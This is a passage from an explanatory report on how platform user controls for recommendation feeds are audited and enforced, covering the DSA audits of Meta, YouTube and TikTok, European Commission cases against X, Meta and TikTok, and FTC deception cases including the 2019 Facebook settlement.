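EY's check of YouTube came closest to testing a user control. EY concluded that the options a user selects "influence the main parameters" of the recommender, but it did not say how much. That conclusion would hold even if an option replaced only one video in a hundred. Feeds also change by themselves, so an auditor who changes a setting will see different videos even if the setting does nothing. To separate the setting's effect from these other changes, EY would have needed a matched account whose settings it left alone.

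When EY audited Meta, it checked the menu for the feed options. This shows that users can find an option, but not that their feed changes when they use it. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two apps quite differently. EY found the options "directly and easily accessible", but a Dutch court ruled a year later that Meta had breached this requirement.

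Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and the team couldn't verify that the auditors had carried out the procedures they described.

### Why the candid auditor gave the negative conclusion

KPMG tried to determine whether changing TikTok's options had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the evaluation period, which was a harder task than EY set itself at Meta. TikTok had kept changing its systems, and KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes".

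Auditors can't give a clean conclusion without evidence. The negative conclusion therefore means that KPMG lacked evidence, not that it found a broken control.

The audits don't show that TikTok's options were worse than Meta's, although their conclusions alone could give that impression. EY could answer its question about Meta by looking at a screen. KPMG would probably have reached a positive conclusion if it had asked only whether TikTok's menu existed. If EY had asked whether Facebook's options kept working through ten months of changes to the models, it might also have lacked enough evidence.

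This gives auditors an incentive to ask easy questions, because a firm that asks a demanding one is more likely to disappoint the client, who can hire someone else next year. Solarova and colleagues call this risk "audit capture", though they don't accuse EY of choosing an easy method to please its clients. They mention rotating the firms or having the state fund them as possible remedies. Rotation alone wouldn't help much if every new firm could still choose its own question. A common test for all platforms would help, because a bad result would then be harder to blame on a strict auditor.

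Even a good audit can go out of date quickly. Researchers had been able to study the features TikTok used to explain its recommendations, but Solarova and colleagues report that these features had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper. An audit that correctly confirmed the explanations were there would have misled users who read it after they disappeared.

### What behavioural tests would add, and what they would miss

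Solarova and colleagues want the official audits to include algorithm audits like those researchers already run, lasting days or weeks and using a measure chosen in advance. To test the feed without profiling, half of the accounts could watch poker videos and half gardening videos before all of them switched profiling off. If the poker accounts still got more poker videos than the gardening accounts, the option would have failed, even if it was easy to find.

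The team's worked example tests whether a platform profiles minors for advertising. It would compare accounts aged 14 to 17 with accounts aged 18 to 25 that have the same interests, each using the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts received significantly fewer ads on their topic of interest than the adults' accounts did.

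The proposed rule treats the lack of a significant difference between a minor's ads and an adult's as proof that the platform profiled the minor. In the December 2025 TikTok audit, the 16-year-old account interested in beauty saw one formal ad about beauty and the matching adult account saw two. One isn't significantly fewer than two, so under the rule TikTok would have been profiling the minor. Yet only 5 percent of the minor's formal ads were about beauty, compared with 29 percent for minors with other interests. The audit avoided this mistake by using the 29 percent figure as a baseline, and an official test should do the same.

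Solarova and colleagues also concede that auditors would have to build new software for each platform, that scripted accounts don't behave like real people, and that researchers have had trouble reproducing earlier results. These weaknesses are good reasons not to fine a company based on one audit by bots, but they don't justify checking only the menu.

Ordinary assurance methods can also check things that scripted accounts can't. The DSA covers security, content moderation, complaints and internal governance, which an auditor can examine only by reading records and talking to staff. If Ana switches profiling off and her feed doesn't change, an outsider knows only that something went wrong, but an auditor with inside access could find out whether the app failed to save her choice, the ranking system ignored it, or one of twenty models never received it.

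The two methods would work best together, and auditors can combine them without a new law. The assurance standard already lets auditors repeat a procedure themselves, which could include opening matched accounts and using the controls.

It is still unclear whether later rounds of audits improved. The study covers only the first round, and Solarova and colleagues expect the practice to evolve. Newer reports would show progress if the auditors stated how much an option changed the feed, compared accounts that used it with accounts that didn't, and repeated the test during the year. If they still reported only that an option was available, they would have learned little from KPMG's difficulty.

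### The European Commission's cases

The Commission can punish failures that an auditor can only report. After an investigation, it usually sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then read the evidence and reply. The case may end with commitments that the Commission makes legally binding, or with a decision that the company broke the law. Such a decision can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

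By 5 December 2026, of the cases below only the one against X had led to a fine.

| Company | Subject | Stage | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Decision of 5 December 2025; X has challenged it in court | €120 million |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | None |
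| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, 3 December 2026 | None so far |
| TikTok | Advertising archive | Binding commitments, December 2025 | None |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | None so far |
| TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | None so far |
| TikTok | Repeated harmful content in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 | None so far |

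#### X: a checkmark that anyone could buy

The decision against X was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). Its best-known part concerns the blue checkmark. X called accounts with the mark "verified", but anyone could buy it without X meaningfully checking who they were (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission found that this deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation.

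The checkmark is a form of transparency because it is meant to give Ana information about the person behind a post. It is much easier to test than a ranking signal, since an investigator can buy a checkmark and see whether X asks for proof of identity.

Getting X to change has taken longer. The company had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the advertising archive and data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The plan the Commission later accepted runs until January 2027, 13 months after the fine.

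X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, and the next day the Commission said it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If X wins, the EU will lose its first test of whether a misleading label breaks the DSA.

#### Meta: from 20 clicks to two

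The Commission's case about reporting on Facebook and Instagram concerns tools that affect what stays on the platform rather than what the recommender selects. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it unnecessarily hard to report illegal content. Reaching the reporting tool took between 11 and 20 clicks. Meta has now promised to cut this to two clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). It has also promised to fill in some details for logged-in users, let them choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and remove language that the Commission called "emotionally manipulative", such as messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first.

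People who appeal the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to make the changes.

Anyone can check the promise by counting clicks, which makes it far better than a promise of "more control". But a shorter reporting process doesn't guarantee that Meta will act on a report. A thorough tester would also report clearly illegal content and record how many reports led to its removal.

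Three days later the Commission announced a preliminary finding of another problem with Meta's reporting tools. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads with billions of views in the EU. The Commission found that Meta hadn't given users adequate tools to report these ads, and it wants people to be able to report them easily in bulk. Scammers often post ads automatically from fake accounts. Even after Meta had kept its promise, a user who found 500 copies of the same scam would still need at least 1,000 clicks to reach the reporting tool for all of them.

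Neither case deals with Meta's feed without profiling. On that subject, enforcement has come from the Dutch courts.

#### TikTok: when watching counts for more than a complaint

The Commission's November finding against TikTok bears most directly on Ana's problem. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which a person who watches a few videos on a subject gets more and more of them. The Commission is concerned about videos on sadness, weight loss and body image rather than poker. Fifty dieting videos in a row could make an eating disorder worse, even if each one is harmless on its own and complies with TikTok's rules.

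The Commission found TikTok's user controls ineffective, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Pressing "Not interested" may not change what a person sees, because TikTok prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the finding the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

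The Commission's claim that the button "may not" be enough fits the results of the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Pressing the button on every cooking video removed most of them, but in some later runs it did no better than skipping, and in some the topic came back once an account simply watched. The Commission's finding does not prove that the button does nothing.

TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment, which the DSA requires, that repeated viewing can harm people's well-being even when every video follows the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that TikTok put this risk in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", rated the whole category "Medium-High", and lowered the rating to "Medium" after counting its safeguards.

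TikTok supported its lower "Medium" rating with evidence that doesn't measure how well its main safeguard works. That safeguard is what TikTok calls dispersion models, which it uses to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row, though it doesn't state how many are too many. The evidence it cited was its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the dispersion models deal with videos that TikTok allows. As Isola argues, removal figures can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

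Isola also criticises TikTok for measuring its user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by their effect. Many people can use a tool that does nothing. TikTok could measure the effect by first giving a new tool to a random half of its users and comparing them with the rest.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to find and use, test its algorithm regularly and stop basing recommendations on viewing time. Removing viewing time would have a large effect. In the invented example of Ana's feed, the poker video stayed on top after she pressed "Not interested" because watching added 6 points to its score. Without those points, it would score −1.95 and rank below the gardening video, which would score −0.30.

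However, gardening would also have ranked first before she complained, with a score of −0.30 against −0.35. A viewer who loves poker but never presses "Like" would lose it from the top of the feed too. A narrower rule could let platforms use viewing time as a signal, but not to override an explicit request to see less of something. That would solve Ana's problem, though it wouldn't protect a person with an eating disorder who never presses the button, so the Commission's stricter remedy is easier to justify for subjects like dieting.

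TikTok can still contest all of this. The November finding was the fifth preliminary finding against the company. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains that none of the five has had far-reaching consequences, although the Commission could already intervene. The preliminary stage protects a company from being punished on untested evidence, but it also leaves users with the old feed while the case goes on.

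### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, and no general federal law requires Meta to offer a "Not interested" button or explain why Ana is seeing a post. But if a company tells people what a feature does, the description must not be deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

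The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC presumes that an express claim about a product is material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person lost money.

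Meta promises that users can stop suggested posts for 30 days. If the posts came back after ten days for everyone, the claim would be false. It would probably also be material, since someone who wanted a break from suggestions might otherwise have deleted the app. A statement like "striving to be more transparent" is much harder to challenge because it makes no factual claim about the product.

The label "Not interested" falls between these. The FTC considers what a reasonable person would understand from the whole presentation, and careful wording on a help page doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression on the main screen. If most users believed the button removed a topic, and the company encouraged that belief, a regulator could argue the button was deceptive. The company would reply that the words express only the user's opinion. A survey of what users think the button does would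 be important evidence for both sides.

A case is simpler when the company's claim includes a number. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53 percent accurate on general text, little better than chance. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without evidence. If a platform advertised that "Not interested" removed 90 percent of unwanted videos, researchers with matched accounts could test that claim in the same way. This may be one reason platforms don't publish such figures.

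#### The 2019 case against Facebook

The FTC's largest case about user control ended in July 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The company was already under a 2012 FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting how far users could control the privacy of their information. That order largely explains the size of the penalty, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5 but can seek heavy penalties from one that breaks an existing order. Many state laws allow penalties for a first violation.

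One of the FTC's claims was that Facebook violated the 2012 order by misleading tens of millions of users about their control over face recognition. In April 2018 Facebook updated its data policy to say that it would use the technology to recognise users in photos if they had the setting turned on. This suggested that face recognition was off until a user turned it on. But these users still had an older setting, "Tag Suggestions", which was on by default.

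The FTC objected to the mismatch between Facebook's description of the setting and its default. A person who read the policy and believed that face recognition was off had no reason to look for a switch. The switch itself may have worked perfectly, in which case a test of it would have given Facebook a good result.

Facebook also asked people for their phone numbers to make their accounts more secure, but didn't adequately disclose that it used the numbers for advertising too. Outside researchers, including Piotr Sapiezynski, had exposed this in 2018 by adding a number to an account for security purposes and finding that advertisers could later use it to reach that account. The FTC treated the inadequate disclosure as a deceptive practice under Section 5, separate from the breaches of the order.

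Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement also required the company to get users' express consent before using face recognition in ways materially beyond what it had told them.

### What internal documents can prove

The phone number example shows how much outsiders can discover with a few accounts. Outsiders could also have found some accounts on which "Tag Suggestions" was on by default, but only Facebook's records, which a government investigator can demand, could show that this was true for tens of millions of people.

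If true, New York's allegation about TikTok's placebo reset tool shows even more clearly why those records matter. Suppose a company gave such a tool to 5 percent of its users. If a team tested the reset with 20 new accounts, there would be about a 36 percent chance that none of them got the fake tool, and the team would then report that the reset worked. If one account did get it, the team might attribute the result to chance or a bug. The company's records would show which users received the fake tool, who approved the experiment and what those people knew.

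The problem in New York's allegation is that users in the placebo group believed the reset button worked. A teenager who presses it to escape videos about self-harm needs it to work, and would have no way of knowing that she was in the group for whom it didn't. Placebo groups are a respectable research method in themselves, and Mozilla used one to test YouTube's buttons.

Internal measurements can also reveal effects too small for outsiders to see. In October 2024, faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok exposed parts of the company's documents, which NPR reported. In a test of TikTok's 60-minute screen-time prompt for teenagers, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4 percent. If teenagers' daily use typically varied by an hour around the average, a comparison of two random groups would need about 25,000 teenagers in each to have a good chance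 of detecting this difference, which TikTok could do in a routine experiment.

The reminder's weak effect doesn't by itself prove deception, since TikTok could correctly say that it offered the reminder and teenagers ignored it. The weak effect becomes damaging if the company told parents that the reminder would substantially reduce screen time while knowing that it hardly did. According to NPR, one of TikTok's measures of success for the tool was public trust in the platform through media coverage, and a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". TikTok responded that the lawsuit took selected quotations and outdated documents out of context.

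That reply deserves some weight, because lawyers choose the documents that help their case, and a project manager's remark may not have been the company's policy. The usage figures are better evidence than the remark because TikTok could rebut them with the full results of its experiment. Documents also describe the product at the time they were written, and the company may have improved it since. Researchers could use matched accounts to test whether a reset tool works today, and the old records to check whether the company told the truth about it at the time.

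A regulator with access to records could also check Meta's statement that "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of similar posts, a score that outsiders can't see. The regulator could ask for the scores of a thousand such posts before and after users pressed the button, and ask how long any change lasted.
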